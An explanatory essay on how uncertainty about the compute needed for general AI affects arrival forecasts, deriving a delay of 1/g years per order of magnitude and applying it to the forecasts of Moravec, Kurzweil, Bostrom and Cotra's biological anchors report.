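# How much uncertainty about the compute needed for general AI matters for forecasts of its arrival

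## From a compute requirement to an arrival date

General AI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Forecasters have tried to date its arrival by surveying researchers, running prediction markets and counting computations. With the last method, they estimate how much computation it would take to build such a system, and then when somebody will have that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a version of it in 1988 to predict human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to a history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The most influential modern version is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020, which uses the human brain and its evolution as reference points, or anchors.

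Nobody knows how much computation general AI needs. The central values of Cotra's anchors run from about $10^{28}$ to about $10^{41}$ arithmetic operations, according to a 2022 visual guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Forecasters disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, write that modest changes in the biological estimates can shift the predicted date by decades. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the strange assortment of anchors made little difference to the same forecast, since dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes the estimates. Which view is right depends on how fast the available computation is growing, and a short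 derivation shows exactly how.

### The crossing condition

Developers build a modern AI model by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers over and over until it performs well on a large body of data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic operations, called FLOP (short for floating-point operations), and forecasters measure a training run by its total FLOP. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, so a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger.

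Raw FLOP are an incomplete measure because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer of them. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image classifiers, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. The best 2019 design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Over the same years, hardware improving at the traditional pace of Moore's law would have become about 11 times more efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains would come to a factor of nearly 500.

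Effective compute is the quantity that captures this multiplication: training compute times the gain from better algorithms since some base year. The compute requirement is the effective compute at which general AI could be trained, and the crossing date is when available effective compute reaches it. Epoch AI published an interactive model in 2023 that states the condition in its barest form. (Its milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) With $R$ for the requirement, the milestone is achievable in year $t$ if

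$$A(t)\cdot I(t)\cdot F(t) > R.$$

Here $A$ is the algorithmic gain since the base year, $I$ is the money spent on the largest training run, and $F$ is the number of FLOP that a unit of money buys. Suppose the requirement $R$ is $10^{30}$ FLOP, the largest run so far amounts to $10^{26}$ effective FLOP, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Effective compute then reaches the requirement in four years. If the requirement is $10^{31}$ FLOP instead, it takes five.

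This calculation gives the date at which training becomes possible. A developer must still decide to train the system, and the training run takes time, but a fixed delay shifts every date equally, so it doesn't change the gaps between the dates for different compute requirements.

### Why the requirement needs a base year

A compute requirement in FLOP is meaningful only if it specifies which algorithms will use the compute. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP for general AI with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the equivalent requirement with 2023 algorithms is 27 times smaller, about $4 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's interactive model uses 2023 algorithms, so comparing its requirement directly with Davidson's would introduce an error of nearly one and a half orders of magnitude,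 separate from any real disagreement between them.

Dividing the crossing condition by $A$ gives an equivalent picture. Davidson's post includes a diagram of this kind, in which the size of the largest training run rises over time while the FLOP needed to train general AI fall, and the crossing date is where the lines meet. Mixing the two pictures counts algorithmic progress twice, once as growth in effective compute and again as a shrinking requirement.

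The single multiplier $A$ is an approximation, and maybe a poor one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older type of network it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So the gain from switching depends on the size of the model being trained. Gundlach and colleagues also show that progress can look exponential when measured against one old algorithm and be zero when measured against another. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and omits the supply of data, but defends the measure because few other factors predict AI progress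 as well.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual model, which multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency, with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow threefold a year under the usual model but would eventually stop growing under the alternative. The paper acknowledges that researchers may have favoured algorithms suited to large scales because scales were growing, in which case the past pattern is a weak guide to what they would find if training runs stopped growing.

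### The delay per order of magnitude

Let $x(t)$ be the base-ten logarithm of effective compute at time $t$, and let $r$ be the base-ten logarithm of the requirement. On this scale a tenfold larger requirement is simply one unit more. The crossing date $t^*$ satisfies

$$x(t^*) = r.$$

Now raise the requirement slightly, by $dr$. The crossing moves later by some short time $dt^*$, and during that time effective compute has to grow by exactly the extra amount:

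$$x'(t^*)\,dt^* = dr.$$

The slope $x'(t^*)$ is the growth rate at the crossing date, in orders of magnitude a year. Call it $g$. Then

$$\frac{dt^*}{dr} = \frac{1}{g}.$$

A small increase in the requirement therefore delays arrival by $1/g$ years per order of magnitude. Growth by a factor of $k$ a year corresponds to $g = \log_{10} k$.

| Growth of effective compute | $g$ (orders of magnitude a year) | Years per order of magnitude | Delay if the requirement is 1,000 times higher, at constant growth |
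|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 0.40 | 2.5 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6x a year | 0.56 | 1.8 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7x a year | 1.03 | about 1 | 2.9 years |

These rates come from forecasts and data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 3.6x as the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and 10.7x as the growth that Epoch AI's later figures imply. The 2.5x row is about the product of Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), separately multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from rising investment and 3x from better algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10x. At that rate, each additional order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays arrival by one year.

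The $g$ in the rule is the growth rate at the crossing, so somebody who expects general AI in 2040 needs the growth rate of 2040. Today's rate helps determine when the crossing comes, but it doesn't directly affect how much a higher requirement would delay it. There are reasons to expect the two rates to differ. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy, any of which could slow growth, and the automation of AI research by AI, which could speed it up.

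For a large change in the requirement, one growth rate may not be enough. The exact delay between requirements $r_1$ and $r_2$ adds up $1/g$ over every level in between:

$$\Delta t = \int_{r_1}^{r_2} \frac{dr}{g(r)},$$

where $g(r)$ is the growth rate at the moment effective compute passes level $r$. Say effective compute grows tenfold a year until it reaches $10^{30}$ FLOP and by 78% a year (a quarter of an order of magnitude) from then on. Raising the requirement from $10^{28}$ to $10^{30}$ costs two years. Raising it from $10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ costs eight.

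Sarma and colleagues claim that modest changes in the compute requirement shift the arrival date by decades. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, the requirement must rise by some twenty orders of magnitude to delay arrival by two decades. At 2.5x a year, it must rise by eight. Neither change is modest, even by the standards of this subject. But if investment and algorithms have stalled by the time available compute reaches the requirement, and only hardware is still improving, at 1.5x a year, each further order of magnitude adds 5.7 years, and three and a half add two decades. The claim therefore holds only if growth slows a great deal from its recent pace before general AI arrives.

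### Three growth curves

A growth curve is the assumed path of effective compute, or of some measure of capability, over time. Most published forecasts use one of three shapes. In exponential growth, effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year, so the growth rate $g$ is constant and each further order of magnitude in the requirement adds the same delay. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so $g$ rises and each further order of magnitude adds less delay than the last. Logistic growth starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling, so $g$ falls towards zero, each further order of magnitude adds more delay, and a requirement above the ceiling is never met.

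The shapes are hard to tell apart early on. Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions would make even a strongly superexponential process become an S-curve, but they say it is unknown at what point this would happen to automated AI research. One forecast can therefore follow different curves at different levels, and the rule applies to the curve it is following when the requirement is met.

### The median date and the spread of dates

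"Uncertainty about the compute requirement hardly matters" can mean that it hardly moves the median arrival date, or that it hardly widens the range of plausible dates. People often confuse these two claims, but the first can be true while the second is false.

If the growth curve is fixed and only the requirement is uncertain, the median arrival date is the date when compute reaches the median requirement, because a higher requirement always means a later date. A forecaster who becomes less sure of the requirement but keeps the same median therefore keeps the same median date. Each order of magnitude added to the median requirement delays that date by $1/g$ years, where $g$ is the growth in compute in orders of magnitude per year, and each one removed brings it forward by the same amount.

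If compute grows exponentially, the range of arrival dates in years equals the range of compute requirements in orders of magnitude divided by $g$, the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. If a forecaster is 80% confident that the requirement lies within a band ten orders of magnitude wide, the corresponding band of dates is 25 years wide at 2.5x growth a year and a little under ten years wide at 10.7x. Faster growth narrows the range of dates, but ten years is still a long time to someone deciding what to prepare for.

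When growth slows along the way, the range of arrival dates also becomes lopsided. In Epoch AI's interactive model, the median date for transformative AI is 2029. The 10th percentile is 2025, four years earlier, and the 90th is 2084, 55 years later, so quoting only the median would be badly misleading. The model caps both the total gain from algorithms and the share of world output spent on a training run. Simulations that draw a low compute requirement reach it while growth is still fast, but those that draw a high one may reach it only after the caps have begun to slow growth. The requirement accounts for only part of the spread, because the model also draws growth rates and caps at random.

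Rapid growth makes it harder to predict how much effective compute there will be in a given year, but easier to predict when it will reach a given level. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or faster growth the margins of uncertainty "rapidly explode", to the point where a median may be of little use for making decisions. This is a fair description of forecasts for a given year. If effective compute might grow 5x or 20x a year, the two possibilities are a factor of about 1,000 apart after five years. However, it would grow 10,000-fold in 5.7 years at the slower rate and 3.1 years at the faster one.

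A distribution over requirements may also assign some probability to the case where no amount of compute would be enough with the base year's algorithms, as Davidson notes of Cotra's framework. In the simplest treatment, those cases have no crossing date. If they take up 15% of the probability, the median date becomes roughly the 59th percentile of the dates in the remaining cases, which is usually a small shift. There is no 90th percentile date, because only 85% of the probability has a date at all.

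## Steady exponential growth: every factor of ten costs the same number of years

Long before anyone trained a large language model, forecasters were arguing that errors in the compute requirement hardly matter. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the human brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Computing had been getting cheaper for a century, and Kurzweil extrapolated that 1,000 dollars would buy a brain's worth of it around 2023. He acknowledged that other estimates of the brain's capacity were higher or lower, but argued that even errors of orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years, about six for a factor of 100.

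According to Kurzweil, computer power per dollar was doubling about once a year. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so at that rate it would take about six or seven years.

Kurzweil's forecast uses the operations per second needed to run something like a brain, whereas later forecasts use the total FLOP needed to train one. The rule of $1/g$ years per order of magnitude applies to both, since it requires only a growing quantity and a level for it to reach. But these early forecasts give dates only for the hardware. Kurzweil said human-level machines would also need the right software, which he expected to come largely from reverse engineering the brain.

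### The early hardware forecasts

Moravec (1998) estimated the compute needed to match the human brain in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by starting from the retina, whose circuits neuroscientists understand unusually well. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second. Moravec expected computers of that power to cost 1,000 dollars in the 2020s.

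In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by counting signals in the brain. He assumed $10^{11}$ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives a little over $10^{17}$ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$. Bostrom then extrapolated with computer power doubling every 12 months or every 18 months.

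| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | 1,000-dollar computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, lower bound | $10^{14}$ | best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | $10^{17}$ | best supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 1,000-dollar computer | about 2023 |

In a note, Bostrom adds that raising the upper bound by another factor of ten would delay the hardware by three to five years. This matches the time tenfold growth takes, which is 3.3 years at the shorter of the two doubling times and 5.0 years at the longer.

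Moravec's date is about twenty years later than Bostrom's for the same requirement of $10^{14}$, mostly because they assumed different budgets. Moravec thought that nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he based his date on when the price would fall to 1,000 dollars. A fall from 30 million dollars to 1,000 is four and a half orders of magnitude, which takes 15 years at one doubling a year. A tenfold larger budget brings the crossing date forward by as much as a tenfold smaller requirement does.

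In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether it would make sense to fire most AI researchers and give their computers to the rest. Moravec replied that moving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would give each a hundredfold more power, "about a seven year advantage", but doubted that so few people could do all the trial and error. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg counted nerve signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and arrived at $10^{16}$ instructions per second, 100 times Moravec's figure. At one doubling a year, that disagreement also shifts the forecast by about seven years.

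Moravec's own estimate of the requirement kept rising. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls a figure of $10^{12}$ operations per second in the 1970s, $10^{13}$ in the mid-1980s and $10^{14}$ in the 1990s. In the 1980s the forecast was for a 10,000-dollar computer with the necessary power by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s it was for a 1,000-dollar computer by about 2030. The target had become 100 times harder, with ten times the power at a tenth of the price, and the date had hardly moved, because newer data showed costs falling faster than Moravec had assumed. (These dates are for affordable hardware. That may be why they moved less than Moravec's dates for human-level machines, which slipped by three decades.)

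### How large an error steady growth can absorb

The argument therefore holds up well for errors of two or three orders of magnitude, at least if growth is as fast as these forecasters believed. It gets weaker as the range widens, because each additional factor of ten adds the same number of years.

Grace (2015) came across both cases in a short article for the research project AI Impacts. Moravec had counted instructions, which Grace could only roughly convert to FLOP/s. Since hardware was getting ten times cheaper about every four years, Grace judged this to be "plenty of precision". Moravec's estimate for the brain converted to about $3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, which in 2015 cost around three dollars an hour to run. On that estimate, hardware had since about 2009 been cheap enough to compete with a worker paid 100 dollars an hour.

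Grace also considered the hardware needed to emulate a brain in detail. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated this at $10^{18}$, $10^{22}$ or $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, depending on how much of the brain's biology the emulation has to include. At four years per order of magnitude, the hardware would compete with the same worker in 12, 28 or 40 years, so between 2027 and 2055. With Moravec's estimate included, the range spans more than eleven orders of magnitude at four years each, which Grace calls a half-century-long haze. Grace thought it well worth reducing this uncertainty, since people who expected the hardware within ten years might act differently from people who expected to wait forty.

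Estimates of training compute can span an even wider range. The central values of Cotra's anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, and uncertainty around each can easily widen the range to twenty. Growing by twenty orders of magnitude takes 50 years if effective compute increases 2.5x a year, and still takes 20 years at 10x a year. Kurzweil's remark about "orders of magnitude" therefore holds for the errors he had in mind, but not for a forecaster who can't say whether the relevant anchor is one human lifetime or the whole of evolution.

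Low estimates become less plausible as computers exceed them without producing general AI. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed the lower bound, reaching $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This is only mild evidence against the lowest requirements, because nobody had tried to use the machine to build general AI. The same postscript extends the range upwards. A Swiss project was simulating neurons in much finer detail than Bostrom had assumed, and simulating a whole brain at that level would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, two orders of magnitude above the old upper bound.

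### When the growth rate matters more than the requirement

A forecaster can be wrong about the growth rate as well. Let $D$ be the distance to the requirement in orders of magnitude, and let effective compute grow at a constant $g$ orders of magnitude a year. The time until the crossing is

$$T = \frac{D}{g}.$$

For small errors,

$$\frac{dT}{T} = \frac{dD}{D} - \frac{dg}{g},$$

and if the errors in $D$ and $g$ are independent, their relative variances add:

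$$\left(\frac{\sigma_T}{T}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\sigma_D}{D}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_g}{g}\right)^2.$$

The larger relative error contributes more to the uncertainty in $T$, and squaring the errors increases its share. If the growth rate is uncertain by 40% and the distance by 20%, the growth rate accounts for four fifths of the variance in $T$.

An error of $dD$ in the requirement moves the date by $dD/g$ years, however far off the goal is. An error of $dg$ in the growth rate moves it by about $D\,dg/g^2$ years, which is proportional to the distance. For example, Bostrom's lower bound was less than two orders of magnitude away in 1997, and a doubling time of 18 months instead of 12 delays its date by four years. His upper bound was about five orders of magnitude away, and the same change delays its date by nine years.

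AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of when a million dollars would buy a machine capable of each kind of emulation. They extrapolated separately from supercomputers and from commodity computers, which had been improving more slowly.

| FLOP/s needed | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 2019 | 2042 | 23 years |
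| $10^{22}$ | 2033 | 2068 | 35 years |
| $10^{25}$ | 2044 | 2087 | 43 years |

Going from the lowest requirement to the highest adds 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the commodity trend. Switching from the supercomputer trend to the commodity trend adds 23 to 43 years, depending on the requirement. So here, seven orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain's computing requirement matter about as much as uncertainty about which price series to extrapolate.

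In Cotra's forecast the growth rate mattered more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to general AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, and says that at this scale the differences between the more plausible anchors barely register next to the error in algorithmic progress. The formula gives the following times to the crossing:

| Distance | Growth of 3.6x a year | Growth of 10.7x a year |
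|---|---|---|
| 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| 15 orders of magnitude | 27.0 years | 14.6 years |

Making the requirement 1,000 times larger costs 5.4 years at the slower rate. Correcting the growth rate from 3.6x to 10.7x removes about ten. To have the same effect at the slower rate, the requirement would have to be wrong by five and a half orders of magnitude. (An 85% increase in $g$ is too large for the small-error formula. The logarithms still work, because $\ln T = \ln D - \ln g$ holds for errors of any size.)

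This comparison assumes a distance of twelve orders of magnitude, which shrinks as compute grows. Six years of growth at 10.7x a year cover about six orders, so an uncertainty of three orders in the requirement goes from a quarter of the distance in 2020 to half of what remains. If the growth rate is uncertain by 30%, the two errors contribute equally at a distance of ten orders, and the requirement contributes more at shorter distances. People who think general AI is far off should therefore worry mostly about growth, while those who think it is near should worry relatively more about the requirement, though their total error in years is smaller.

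The assumption of independence is also questionable. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that measured algorithmic progress differs by up to a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. If general AI is very hard with today's algorithms, better algorithms may also reduce its compute requirement unusually fast. $D$ and $g$ would then tend to be high together, and the errors would partly cancel.

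A change in the assumed growth rate was enough to move Moravec's forecast. In 2009, as Grace recounts, he believed that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that computers would need another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. His estimate of the requirement was still $10^{14}$ instructions per second. Home computers had reached about $10^{10}$, and at the one doubling a year he had reported in 1998, the remaining four orders of magnitude would have taken only 13 years. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that prices in 2015 were in line with the earlier forecast.

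A forecaster can also measure the growth of the wrong quantity. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but according to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second because funding per researcher fell as fast as prices did. AI researchers used 10-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s and 10,000-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. A forecaster in 1960 who extrapolated the price of computing would have expected steady progress towards the requirement, but $g$ was close to zero for thirty years for the computers that AI researchers used.

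### Growth whose rate also rises

Kurzweil concluded that growth in computer speed per dollar was double-exponential rather than steady, meaning that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. In a set of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

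Kurzweil's explanation is that computers help people to design better computers, and that spending on computing also rises. The appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) works this out. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computer power per dollar is proportional to it. New knowledge accumulates in proportion to computer power times the resources $N$ devoted to computing:

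$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,N\,W.$$

With constant resources, $W$ grows exponentially. If resources also grow exponentially, as $N = N_0 e^{kt}$, the solution is

$$W \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{cN_0}{k}\,e^{kt}\right),$$

which has an exponential inside an exponential. (The algebra in the 2001 essay ends in an expression that, read literally, has $t^2$ in the exponent and so grows more slowly. The appendix has the correct solution.)

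For the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys in year $y$, Kurzweil fitted

$$C(y) = 10^{\,6.00\,(20.40/6.00)^{(y-1900)/100}\,-\,11.00}.$$

Setting $C$ equal to a requirement of $10^r$ and solving for the year gives

$$y^* = 1900 + 81.7\,\ln\!\left(\frac{r+11}{6}\right), \qquad \frac{dy^*}{dr} = \frac{81.7}{r+11}.$$

An extra order of magnitude thus adds 3.0 years at a requirement of $10^{16}$, 2.2 years at $10^{26}$ and 1.7 years at $10^{36}$. The dates that Kurzweil lists show this decline. The computing power of one human brain costs 1,000 dollars around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and that of ten billion brains costs 1,000 dollars around 2049 and one cent around 2059. Each step from one date to the next is five orders of magnitude in computing power per dollar, and the steps take 14, 12 and 10 years.

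But the acceleration is slow, so it makes almost no difference over a small range. The 2005 appendix also gives $10^{19}$ calculations per second as an alternative to $10^{16}$, in case a machine has to simulate the finer behaviour of every neuron. The fitted curve reaches the higher figure 8.6 years after the lower one, compared with 9.1 years if growth had continued at the rate it had at $10^{16}$. Going from $10^{16}$ to $10^{36}$ takes 45 years on the fitted curve, compared with 60 at that constant rate.

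The curve also never reaches infinity at a finite date. It eventually crosses every requirement, however large, and each further order of magnitude takes some time. Other growth laws do reach infinity at a finite date, and the appendix shows that knowledge would do so if it grew at a rate proportional to its own square. Kurzweil rejected such laws because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the double exponential fitted the data. Sandberg tried fitting Moravec's price data to a hyperbola, which does become infinite at a finite date, and found that the growth was faster than exponential but not hyperbolic.

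It is doubtful that hardware prices have kept to Kurzweil's curve since then. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that they had. Its fit implied that price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years by 2023 and might improve a thousandfold by 2030, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential extrapolation. But Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors (the chips used to train AI) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that speed per dollar doubled only about every 2.5 years. A former chip designer replied to the post that successive hundredfold improvements, starting in 1997, had taken six, nine and eleven years.

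The post's own table gives its argument little support. The best chip in it delivers about $10^{14}$ operations per second for 1,000 dollars, while Kurzweil's formula gives $10^{16}$ for 2023. One commenter argued that another chip in the table performs several times better than listed, which would close part of the gap. Kurzweil had also assumed that designers would build special circuits for neural calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing, so the absence of such circuits could explain most of a missing factor of 100. Closing a gap of that size takes about six years at the rate Kurzweil projected and nearly 17 at the rate Epoch AI measured.

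Effective compute has grown much faster than Kurzweil's curve, which rises by a third of an order of magnitude a year in 2023. The estimate based on Epoch AI's data is 10.7x a year, about three times that rate on a logarithmic scale. Most of this growth comes from larger budgets and better algorithms, which Kurzweil's curve leaves out because it shows only how much computing power $1,000 will buy.

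## The biological anchors forecast and its fixed growth rates

The early forecasts combined the falling price of computing with a single estimate of the compute required. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) added forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, and replaced the single estimate with a probability distribution. The report estimates when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI (TAI) as one large model, with a median of about 2050. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much that date depends on the compute requirement and how much on the growth rates.

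### From a brain to a training requirement

Cotra took the human brain to perform about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or $10^{16}$ FLOP per "subjective second". This is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in a second. Going by the neural networks of 2020, a model of that size would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training then takes

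$$C = F \cdot H \cdot K P^{\alpha}$$

In the biological anchors forecast, training a model takes $F H K P^{\alpha}$ FLOP, where $F$ is the computation per subjective second, $H$ is the "effective horizon" in subjective seconds, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training samples. The number of samples rises with the number of parameters, $P$, raised to a power $\alpha$ of about 0.8.

The effective horizon $H$ is how long the model has to run before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. This takes a second or less for predicting the next word, but could take months or years for learning a new profession. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into three anchors: short (up to 1,000 seconds), medium (up to a million seconds, or 12 days) and long (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years). The compute requirement is proportional to $H$,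 so it grows by a factor of about 1,000 from each anchor to the next. The median requirements are roughly $10^{31}$, $3 \times 10^{34}$ and $10^{38}$ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach peak productivity, which gives $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra then multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. The genome anchor assumes a long horizon but only $7.5 \times 10^8$ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. For the evolution anchor, Cotra imagined $10^{21}$ creatures with the nervous system of a small worm, each performing $10^4$ FLOP/s for $10^{16}$ seconds, for a total of $10^{41}$ FLOP.

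Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor a probability of 30%, the short horizon 20%, the long horizon 15%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% went to requirements above all of the anchors, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because, if $10^{24}$ or $10^{25}$ FLOP were enough, a wealthy company could already have paid for the training run and made a fortune. For the same reason, she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's $10^{23}$ FLOP and discounted everything up to $10^{27}$, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, so if the genome anchor were right, training a small model to pick up new video games quickly should have cost only about two million dollars. But researchers had tried to build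 such models and failed.

The anchors with lower requirements than the medium-horizon anchor have 35% of the probability between them, and those with higher requirements also have 35%, so the median of the whole distribution is close to the medium-horizon median of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. But Matthew Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that the distribution assigns non-negligible probability to everything from $10^{24}$ to $10^{50}$ FLOP.

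### Growth rates and ceilings

The growth forecasts are much simpler. A dollar buys $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP in 2025, which doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches $10^{24}$. The largest training run costs a billion dollars in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three and a half years, up to a ceiling, with both the rate and the ceiling depending on the anchor. Cotra thought that if the requirement was already low, researchers would have less room to reduce it further.

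Suppose that each quantity grows at its stated rate until it hits its ceiling. For the medium-horizon anchor, the three growth rates add up to

$$g = 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.42$$

orders of magnitude a year, for hardware, spending and algorithms respectively. At that rate, each order of magnitude in the requirement takes 2.4 years. Algorithms reach their ceiling in 2040 and spending reaches its own in 2042 (taking the American economy of 2020 as 21 trillion dollars). From then on only cheaper hardware and economic growth remain, $g$ falls to 0.13, and an order of magnitude takes 7.5 years. Effective compute passes $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP in about 2044, just after this slowdown.

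| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Largest gain from algorithms | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | 100x | 2028 |
| Short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | 100x | 2035 |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | 1,000x | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | 1,000x | 2044 |
| Long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | 10,000x | 2063 |
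| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | 100,000x | 2078 |

The crossing dates come from this simplified calculation. The full model, in which growth slows gradually towards each ceiling and every anchor has its own wide distribution, gives a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. These refinements could easily explain the eight-year difference, which amounts to only about one order of magnitude at the slower growth rate.

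The published probabilities show the same slowdown. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability therefore rises by about two percentage points a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.6 a year from 2050 to 2100. If the distribution is spread evenly over about twenty orders of magnitude, each has a probability of about 5%, so the implied growth in effective compute is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year before 2050 and 0.12 after it. These are close to the model's growth rates before and after the ceilings are reached.

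So the forecast's median falls where exponential growth is ending, although people often describe the forecast as an extrapolation of that growth. From that median, a compute requirement ten times lower brings the date forward by about four years, while one ten times higher delays it by more than seven. Epoch AI also reports that Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about the near term, because obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too pessimistic about the long term, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

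### Single numbers for growth

Barnett's main objection was that Cotra used a distribution for the compute requirement but single numbers for the growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending. The final probabilities therefore included her uncertainty about the requirement but not about growth. Cotra had said that she spent most of her time on the requirement, and she warned readers in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux". She also published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast. But readers mostly remembered the headline distribution, which seemed to include all of her uncertainty.

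*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also argues that the report's hardware forecast was too fast. Price-performance had doubled about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and Barnett saw no good reason to expect a return to 2.5 years. He thought there was about an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones were too optimistic. In the simplified calculation, a doubling time of 3.5 years moves the medium-horizon crossing from 2044 to 2050 and the long-horizon crossing from 2063 to 2076. The higher requirement is delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach it has to come from hardware after the other two sources of growth have run out.

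A commenter from the chip industry gave another reason for doubt. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25 years, so by around 2080 a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces far more chips, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. Later measurements supported Cotra's estimate more than Barnett expected. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the processors AI researchers typically use and 2.95 years for the best available at any time. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 years lies between the two.

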